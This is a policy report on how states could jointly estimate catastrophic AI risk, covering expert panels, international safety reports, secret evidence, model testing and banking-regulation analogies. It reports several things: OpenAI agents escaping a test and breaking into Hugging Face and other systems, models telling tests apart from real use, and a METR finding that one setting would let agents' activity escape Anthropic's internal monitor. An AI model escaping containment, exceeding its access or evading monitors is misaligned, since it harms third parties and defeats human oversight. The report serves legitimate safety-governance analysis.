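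*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. A state that required safety expertise and a state that preferred leading engineers could both defend their choice, but they would probably get different estimates.

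Refusals can bias a panel too. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2024 survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited answered.

Governments would probably want to nominate their own experts and could use this to pack the panel, but official selection doesn't necessarily exclude people who worry about catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how well-connected Chinese experts set up CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, in a form that suited domestic politics. CnAISDA raised the standing of people who appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks. These experts might still be reluctant to give an estimate that would embarrass their government.

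*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that the party-state constrains and prods Chinese companies, though Beijing does not fully control them. Western experts also face pressure, since some work for AI companies or depend on government contracts. Delphi hides an expert's name from the other panellists but not necessarily from the organiser, so it offers little protection if the organiser is the government. Cooke's weights don't help either, because an expert can answer every seed question honestly and distort only the answer about catastrophic risk.

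Translation adds another source of error. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If people who share a language and an office can differ that much, states should ask experts for numbers rather than translated phrases. They should describe the events just as carefully, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a question about an "AI safety incident" might bring to mind an accident, an attack or both.

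### Can short-term questions show whom to trust?

One answer to these doubts is to score experts on questions that resolve soon, such as next year's benchmark results or ransomware losses, and to give more weight to those who do well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides data for testing this idea. Its 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes.

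According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, forecasters' accuracy on those 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. On average, they had given a 24.6% chance to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. This is not enough reason to prefer the experts' estimates of risk, which tend to be higher. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and both had expected too much progress in climate technology. The chance of a catastrophe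 also depends on attackers and defences, not only on AI's abilities.

Scores are still useful for removing poor forecasters. Members of the public did far worse than either group, and taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. However, individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. For the same reason, a forecaster who always predicts no disaster gets an excellent score until one occurs.

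Waiting doesn't help much either. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 35% if the true yearly chance of one were 10%, and 99% if it were 0.1%. A decade without a disaster would therefore favour the second panel's estimate by less than three to one, although the two panels' estimates differ a hundredfold.

### A design that states could use

States could run parallel national panels that use the same questionnaire. A joint team would write each question with an exact event, deadline and baseline, and specify which safeguards panellists should assume. Translators would put the questions into each panel's language, and other translators would translate them back to catch changes in meaning. All the panels would use the same answer boxes. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the people who write scenarios separate from those who estimate probabilities, so members of the joint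 team should not sit on the panels.

Each state would choose its own experts under common criteria and publish their mix of fields and employers. Saeri and colleagues treated ten ratings per risk as the minimum for a stable result, which seems a sensible floor for each country. An organisation outside government could hold the experts' names. As a rough check for political pressure, the joint team could give the questionnaire to experts from the same country who work abroad. A large gap between the two groups' answers would be a reason to look closer, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had held back their real views.

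The experts would first answer questions alone, including some seed questions drawn evenly from the participating countries' data, because questions based only on FBI statistics would favour Americans. The panels would then exchange translated, anonymous reasons and answer again. The exchange would be meant to find misunderstandings and missing facts, without pressing anyone to agree. Xiao notes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that Chinese and American experts already meet in unofficial dialogues, which could host some of the discussion.

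States would publish each panel's full distribution from both rounds, with the combined figure under each rule, so that they could see whether their choice of rule affected the decision. Suppose the ceiling is 2% and two panels estimate the risk at 10% and 0.1%. States could then dispute how to combine the estimates, because the arithmetic mean is over the ceiling and the geometric mean of the odds gives a figure under it. If the estimates were 10% and 1%, the choice would not affect the decision, because the two rules give 5.5% and 3.2%, both over the ceiling.

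## How far does the International AI Safety Report supply common evidence?

National panels that estimate the same risk would do better if they started from the same evidence. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and a scientific panel at the United Nations already summarise the evidence on AI for governments.

Governments asked for the Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the first edition came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. The team includes someone who knows how to turn evidence into numerical estimates, because one of the chapter leads is Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, first author of the six-step method for estimating risk.

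Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior researchers include two from Tsinghua University in Beijing and several from American universities. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text. A government's nominee can therefore object to a finding but can't block it.

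For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated representatives to the panel, including China and the UK but not the United States. A nomination is weak backing, because the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. But nominees can correct mistakes before publication, and the United States had nobody on the panel to do that.

Some governments might also object to Britain's role. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The UK's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

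### What the 2026 edition concludes

The International AI Safety Report states that AI models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how much material barriers still limit attackers. An assessor could use these findings to decide which stages of an attack need study, but would still have to choose a baseline for judging whether a model helps "meaningfully".

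The cyber evidence is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. But Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more, so an assessor can't yet tell whether AI raises or lowers total cyber damage.

The 2026 edition concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed to cause a loss of control, but that they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

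Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Benchmarks often seem to overstate a model's usefulness because real tasks are more complex. But models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. An assessor who knows about the gap still doesn't know how far to adjust a score or in which direction.

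The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates both Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face. The team had already published the first of two short updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) in October 2025. Bengio wrote in the update's foreword that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep up.

### The UN's panel of 40

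The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and governments used it as a starting point for discussions on AI governance in Geneva the following week. The next annual report is due before a meeting in New York in May 2027.

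| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than 100, including a writing team of over 30 | 40 members from 37 countries |
| Governments' role | Nominate reviewers | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| China | Nominated a reviewer | Two members |
| United States | No nominee | Two members |
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI, excluding military uses |
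| Approval of the text | Writers' discretion | "Broad consensus" among members |

The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so having two American and two Chinese members does not mean that either government accepts the findings or is committed to them. Russia and Iran, like the United States, nominated nobody to the Safety Report, but each has a national on the panel.

Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this trade-off in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Safety Report's writers have more control over their text than the UN panel has over its own, but the panel has a stronger claim to speak to every government, and its findings do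 not need UN approval.

The two groups largely agree about the dangers. The UN panel also covers biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. It reports that on CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent must reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but says it cannot yet draw a confident conclusion about the size of this risk. States could therefore take a short list of threats from either document.

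The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI, however, and the panel reads this as also excluding chemical and biological misuse to the extent that it concerns the military domain. Its evidence could support a shared estimate of the risk from terrorists, but probably not one that included a government's weapons programme.

### The same words with different meanings

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in a United Nations press release that the *Preliminary Report* created "a shared scientific language", but that language is not settled yet. The Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. Its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together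 in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test. The break-in arguably meets the UN definition of loss of control, because nobody had reliably constrained the agents, but it does not meet the Safety Report's, because people regained control. A state using the UN definition might therefore estimate that a loss of control in the next year is nearly certain, while a state using the Safety Report's might estimate that it is very unlikely. Bengio helped to lead the work on both definitions, so the difference probably doesn't reflect deep disagreement, and states could resolve it by choosing one.

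Other terms also need clear definitions. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses, and warn that the EU's AI Act gives the term another meaning. According to Mila, the UN panel's co-chairs call their report a "common baseline", by which they mean evidence that every government can use, not a baseline for measuring added risk.

The brief's most useful contribution to a common method may be a simple threat model. Bengio explains in the press release that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. An assessor could estimate the probability of each condition given the previous ones, then multiply the probabilities. This would be a start, though it is much cruder than MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of cyberattack steps.

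Critics think the panel pays too little attention to the environment, which companies control. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure to align the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the *Preliminary Report*, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who develop it. The charge seems somewhat overstated, since the press release does describe neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson". But the emphasis would affect an estimate, because assessors who looked only at a model's goals and abilities would give the same risk to a careful company and a careless one.

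### No probability of catastrophe

Neither the Safety Report's executive summary nor the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* gives a probability for any catastrophe. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That statement is consistent with estimates as different as one in a million and one in two.

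The first edition of the Safety Report described how far experts disagree. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a repost of a Guardian article, quotes its passage on loss of control: some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The summary is fair, but it doesn't include the number of experts who hold each view or define "likely" as a percentage, so an assessor can't put it into a risk model.

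Both groups do publish numbers on other subjects. The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios for progress by 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. The UN panel reports economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which automation raises output about tenfold.

The UN panel would have to define a number that governments relied on more carefully than it defined one of its economic figures. The panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters with a median of 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030. The main text describes this as AI's contribution to productivity, but a footnote describes it as total productivity growth, so a reader can't tell whether it includes growth that would have happened without AI. This is a small slip in an economic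 survey, but a similar ambiguity in an estimate of the deaths that AI adds could decide whether a model meets a ceiling.

### Could either group publish agreed inputs?

If every state took the ranges for its risk model from one published table, their estimates would differ for fewer reasons.

The UN panel could plausibly take this on. It may issue briefs between annual reports, and it says it is ready to take new tasks from member states. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, which would allow it to publish a range for the number of ransomware groups but not to recommend a ceiling. The Safety Report's team could probably work faster, since it doesn't need 40 members to agree and has already worked with professional forecasters.

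The number of criminal groups and the damage from a typical attack probably change slowly enough for a yearly report to track. The CyberGym scores suggest that AI's effect on an attack's chance of success changes too fast for that. The experts could instead publish conditional ranges for this effect, such as the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker has a model that completes a given test. Each new model could then be assessed by running the test, without the need for a new expert panel.

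States would still have to do much of the work themselves. Neither group runs its own tests of models, and the UN panel reports that jurisdictions lack comparable evaluation standards. Neither has chosen a baseline for measuring added risk or set a rule for combining experts' probabilities. States would find it hard to leave the choice of baseline to scientists, because it determines which developers are blamed for risk that already exists.

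### How consensus can hide the worst estimates

Estimates of catastrophic risk often depend on a few people who think the danger is much greater than their colleagues do, and a consensus text tends to omit their views. Suppose that each of the UN panel's 40 members estimates the chance that a certain kind of biological attack succeeds. Thirty-six give figures between 0.1% and 1%, averaging 0.4%, and the other four say 20%.

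The panel might publish a range of 0.1% to 1%, which 36 of its 40 members support. A cautious government would assume 1%, the top of the range. But those 36 members' estimates average 0.4% and the other four average 20%, so the average of all 40 is 2.36%. With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the government would expect 1,000 deaths a year, while the panel's average implies 2,360. If the four dissenters had estimated zero instead, the average would be 0.36%, well inside the published range. Leaving out the high extreme therefore distorts the result much more than leaving out the low one.

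A government that sees only the agreed range can't examine the four dissenters' reasons. The dissenters may be wrong, and including them in an average doesn't automatically make it better.

The panel's public statements show some sign of this effect. Its September brief did not predict severe loss of control. Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat", according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. The speech was not a probability estimate, and he may have been trying to persuade governments to act. Still, someone who read only the brief might not realize how worried he was.

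The objection is strongest against the UN panel, whose report reflects a "broad consensus", although no member has to endorse every point. It is weaker against the Safety Report, because government nominees can't veto the text. But neither group has to reduce its members' views to one range. The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, so it could publish all 40 estimates without names, along with the reasons for the highest and lowest. Each state could then apply its own rule for combining the estimates, and other states could check the arithmetic.

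## How can states estimate a risk together when key evidence is secret?

Other states can check the arithmetic behind an estimate only if they can see the numbers used. For the most serious threats, governments and companies keep some of the best evidence secret. They usually have good reasons, but secrecy can also hide manipulation of an estimate.

The table uses Anterola and colleagues' N (attempts a year), P (chance of success) and h (harm per success).

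| Secret evidence | Why its holders withhold it | What it feeds in the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on attackers | It could expose sources or warn the attackers | N, and how skilled the attackers are |
| Classified nuclear and biological knowledge | It would help someone build a weapon | P for each stage, and h |
| Test questions and answers | They could teach misuse or leak into training data | P with AI |
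| Unreleased models | Rivals or spies could steal them | P with AI in the coming months |
| Details of safeguards | They would show attackers how to get around them | The factor for release conditions |
| Commercial data, such as usage logs | Competitors could use it, and it could create legal risks | N with AI, meaning how many attackers use the model |

Secrecy also limits who can grade a test. If a model describes a step in making a weapon, only someone who knows the correct method can tell whether the description would work. A government without such specialists might treat a confident wrong answer as dangerous or overlook a right one. Two states could therefore read the same transcript and estimate different values of P.

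### What one missing number can do

Suppose two states share every part of a biological risk model except their intelligence on how many groups are capable of an attack. The figures are invented. The states agree that each capable group makes one attempt a year, that 0.3% of attempts succeed with the newest AI model, and that each successful attempt kills 10,000 people. Each group then accounts for 1 × 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 expected deaths a year.

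| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Capable groups (secret) | 2 | 40 |
| Expected deaths a year | 60 | 1,200 |
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 0.6% | 11.3% |

Under a ceiling of 100 expected deaths, A would allow the model and B would block it. Their estimates differ by the same factor as their counts, which is 20 here, and the shared method does not limit that factor.

B also can't publish its total without revealing how many groups it is tracking. A knows every other number, so it can divide 1,200 by 30 and get 40. The more of the method states share, the more a published estimate reveals about any input they keep secret.

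B could publish only its verdict. Three groups would mean 90 expected deaths and four would mean 120, so A could infer from "over the ceiling" only that B counts at least four groups. However, verdicts on several models would gradually let A narrow the range, because each model crosses the ceiling at a different number of groups.

The secret count matters less when states compare options for dealing with a single threat, because a safeguard that halves an attack's chance of success halves both states' estimates. But a secret count, like a missing threat, can reverse the ranking of two models that pose different threats. For example, if one model adds 20 deaths a year for every biological group and another adds 200 a year through cyberattacks alone, State A, which counts 2 groups, would expect 40 deaths a year from the first model and consider the second worse. State B, which counts 40 groups,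 would expect 800 from the first model and consider that one worse.

### Who can test American models before release

CAISI has agreements with five leading developers, the widest publicly known access. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

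The newest agreements, signed that month, allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST did not describe any classified tasks or results.

Foreign governments may now see less of CAISI's work. Catenaa's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* describes a directive that moved CAISI's results from public reports to internal government channels. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports only that CAISI's ability to publish is uncertain. CAISI's public findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all concern Chinese models, so they don't provide the same evidence about American ones.

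The White House is also keeping its framework for vetting models secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only selected companies would know the details. The administration later declined to release key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This is arguably a bigger obstacle to a common method than secret results, because states can compare methods without seeing each other's results but can't adopt or criticise a protocol they have never seen.

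The UK has had deep access to some American models. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute models without guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance, CyberScoop reports. But this cooperation is voluntary, and Washington can interrupt it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler explanation, "Because they're American companies". The administration had dropped the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

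The EU has had to wait longer. In June a US export order cut off its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). It had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to an EU spokesman (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

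The EU AI Office can demand documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), it sent both companies requests in October about security, external evaluation and monitoring, after it found the information they had volunteered insufficient. The requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches in such cases. Even if the companies answered fully, the Office would have only their account of their models and could not test the models itself.

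### Sharing the structure but not the details

A state could publish the stages of an attack, a probability range for each one and the reasons for its uncertainty, while leaving out the pathogen, the laboratory method and the names of any groups. Readers could then see which stage affects the result most, but they would have to trust that the secret evidence supports the ranges.

Canada's AI safety institute recommends a similar approach to reporting tests. Its guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, sets five minimum items for evaluators to report:

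- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how
- the exact model and settings
- uncertainty and limitations
- possible conflicts of interest

If a dataset is too dangerous to publish, its creators should explain how they made and validated it, and perhaps include some invented examples. They may also have to withhold most test questions to keep them out of training data, because developers can use even a few published questions to generate similar ones for training.

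When states keep most of a test secret, they can easily leave out the uncertainty in its results. The guidance gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. A government that received only the two scores could mistake noise for a difference in risk.

ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. Successful jailbreaks, for example, could go to members of the Network, though restricting access to members would exclude China.

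States would also need to report how much access to the model testers had when they produced each result. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes six types of access, ranging from sending a model questions to examining its internals, training data or computing infrastructure. It rates each type against seven security risks, such as theft of the model. The framework is meant for independent evaluators, not government regulators, but states could borrow its categories. For example, readers could better interpret a report that a model failed a test if they knew whether the testers had removed the model's safeguards.

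**Cleared joint teams.** Security-cleared people from several states could examine classified evidence together and release only an agreed range. In the example above, a range of 5 to 50 capable groups would settle whether the model is over the ceiling, because even five groups would put it over. A range of 2 to 40 would leave the question open, because two groups would not. Such teams seem feasible among close allies. The United States and China might manage one on terrorist groups, but probably not on state hackers, because each would reveal what it knew about the other's operations.

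### Testing a model without seeing it

A state could send its test to a developer, which would run it and return only the scores. But the developer would see the questions and could train its next model on them. If the developer sent its model to the state instead, it would risk losing control of the weights, the numerical values that training produces. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that a company may even need to restrict which of its own staff can see the weights.

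A pilot announced in August 2026 avoided both problems. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested a Google model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects its contents even from the machine's operator. The institute never saw the model's weights, Google never saw the prompts or the answers, and cryptographic checks let both parties confirm that the model and test data stayed private.

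The pilot used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it was still progress from 2024. That year, Anthropic and the UK institute tried the same software with an old public model, GPT-2, and a public dataset, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software. NIST is also working with OpenMined.

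Tests for catastrophic risk would be harder to run this way. An agent attacking a simulated network needs tools and many hours of computing, and testers need to read its logs to spot cheating or a faulty environment. A state that received only scores could miss an error like the one that lowered Singapore's mathematics result in 2024. The pilot also ran on Google's own cloud, which a rival government might not trust. A government that did trust it would still need separate proof that the model in the enclave was the one the company planned to release.

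### Evaluators inside the developer

A model test protected by an enclave can't show whether the company's staff respond to alarms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside developers and giving them access to systems, staff and documents similar to what employees assessing the same risks have. To protect secrets, the evaluators would use company laptops, work under supervision and face limits on what they could take away. They might also have to wait before joining a competitor.

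In March 2026, one person from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting would make the system mislabel an agent's activity, and most of that activity would then probably escape monitoring. Someone without inside access would have been unlikely to find this flaw, and a risk estimate that relied on Anthropic's own account of its monitoring would have been too low.

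The second trial, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, was more limited. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The alternatives they consider include publishing nothing, stating only that a review took place, and publishing a summary. Under their proposal, developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether each redaction was material to their conclusions. These statements would help other states a great deal, because they would know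 when an estimate depended on something they couldn't see.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators. The evaluators' reports could give every state the same evidence about safeguards and about the risk of losing control of agents inside a company. But states would have to agree on which evaluators to trust, and the Chinese government might not accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company. Developers may also hold back documents for fear that a court will order them to hand over the evaluators' reports. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

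### What nuclear inspections can and can't teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long checked states' claims about nuclear material without seeing everything in their plants. Its inspectors look for missing material by measuring what is there and examining records. Charnock and colleagues note that the rules limit inspectors to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and that the state can send its own people with them. The state must also consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

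States could choose similar points to inspect inside an AI developer, such as its monitoring logs, the controls on its agents and the record of which model it tested. Inspectors could check these without copying the weights or learning how the developer trains its models. Rivals might also find it easier to accept a mixed team if they could approve individual inspectors.

The comparison with IAEA inspections is weaker for what a model can do. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a shortfall is a reason to investigate. Stealing a copy of a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to find, and a low test score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Developers also change their systems often, so a finding can soon be out of date. The IAEA's inspections rest on binding agreements with states, while the embedded assessments so far have been voluntary arrangements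 with companies.

The comparison fails completely for the number of capable attackers. No inspector can visit the groups that an intelligence agency is counting, and the agency could expose its sources by explaining how it counted them. States would have to take each other's ranges on trust, or use their own figures and accept that their totals may differ twentyfold.

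## Do banks that follow one set of rules report the same risk?

Since the 1980s, bank regulators have worked on a similar problem, which is how to hold banks in many countries to one limit when each bank knows more about its own risks than any regulator does. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the common standards, and its members put them into national law. In 2013 the committee covered 27 jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the UK.

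The main limit applies to the capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Capital is roughly the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. To get risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each loan or other asset by a risk weight and adds up the results. A €100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50, so it needs half as much capital as the same loan with a weight of 100%.

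Regulators originally fixed the weights themselves. Under the first Basel accord, every corporate loan in good standing had a weight of 100%, however strong or weak the company (Plosser and Santos, 2014, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*). The second accord (Basel II, 2004) let banks use their own models if a supervisor approved them. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year and, in the advanced version, how much the borrower would owe at that point and what share the bank would lose. A common formula turns these inputs into a risk weight. The formula is designed to require enough capital to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, so it limits exceedance probability.

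Suppose a bank has €80 million of capital and €1 billion of corporate loans. If it would lose 45% of a loan in a default, and the loans have two and a half years to run, the Basel II formula gives these results:

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | €923 million | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 70% | €696 million | 11.5% |
| 0.25% | 49% | €495 million | 16.2% |

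The loans and the capital are the same in every row. If the regulator required a ratio of 10%, the bank would miss the requirement with the first estimate and meet it with the second.

### Identical portfolios, different capital

A low average risk weight may mean that a bank has safe loans or that its model gives lower risk estimates than other banks' models would for the same loans. In 2013 the Basel Committee published three studies that separated these two causes by having banks assess the same borrowers or investments.

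The Basel Committee's study of lending, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), compared how 32 large international banks estimated the risk of the same government, bank and corporate borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. For some outlier banks, the difference could move a capital ratio of 10% down to 8% or up to 12%. Estimates varied most for governments, and the Committee suggests this may be partly because data on borrowers that seldom default is scarce. The study also compared the loan books of more than 100 banks. Most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in what they held, but a material part came from differences in the practices of banks and supervisors.

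The other two studies covered trading, where banks hold shares, bonds, currencies and more complex contracts. Fifteen banks took part in the first. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) traced about a quarter of the variation on a diversified test portfolio to supervisors, who multiply the model's result by a factor they can raise for individual banks. Supervisors typically didn't disclose these decisions.

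The second trading study gave more complex portfolios to 17 banks in nine countries. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the capital required for the largest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Every bank assessed the same portfolio, so differences in holdings could not explain any of this threefold range. Using the same multiplier for every bank did not change the range.

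The Committee then looked at value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. It recalculated each bank's figure using the same length of data, scaling and method of calculating the percentile. This reduced the variation between banks by only about a third. The rest came from differences in the past gains and losses that each bank had calculated for the portfolio. By contrast, when the AI institutes compared their mathematics scores in 2024, correcting two settings closed most of the gap.

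The banks' models still differed in how they combined separate risks. A mixed portfolio is less risky than its parts added together, because the parts rarely all lose money at once. To account for this, the models reduced the sum of the separate risks by between 60% and 87%. Two banks that agreed on every separate risk could therefore differ threefold on the total, with one reporting 40% of the sum and the other 13%.

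The Basel Committee's reviewers rated the written capital rules of Japan, Singapore and Switzerland "compliant" after the countries had made 5, 15 and 22 changes respectively. But the Committee's *Report to G20 Leaders on monitoring implementation of Basel III regulatory reforms* (2013) warned of material variation in banks' results "even for identical hypothetical test portfolios". A peer review of national AI risk methods could likewise find that every state had adopted the agreed text without showing that their estimates were comparable.

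The Committee did not want to remove all the variation. It argued that banks could create additional financial instability if they all used the same model.

### What a decade of harmonization achieved

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, repeats these exercises every year. *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) describes the latest one on trading, in which 43 banks from 13 countries took part. EBA measures dispersion by dividing the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the banks' results by the sum of those quartiles. The last column below converts this into a ratio.

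| Measure | Average dispersion | Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method set by regulators | 8% | 1.2 |
| Value at risk | 14% | 1.3 |
| Value at risk in a crisis period | 27% | 1.7 |
| Losses from defaults and downgrades | 43% | 2.5 |

The figure for the standard method comes from an EBA (2026) summary. Even this method leaves some room for disagreement, such as over which sector a company belongs to.

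Dispersion in ordinary value at risk has roughly halved since the 2021 exercise, when it was 27%. In the crisis version, each bank chooses its own period of stress, and the results are closer when EBA compares only banks that chose 2008–2009. Dispersion for defaults and downgrades is 43%, the same as in 2021. These are the rarest events in the table, so their dispersion is probably the best guide to how estimates of AI catastrophes would vary. The Basel Committee found that the banks' assumptions about which borrowers would default together also had a strong effect on the variation.

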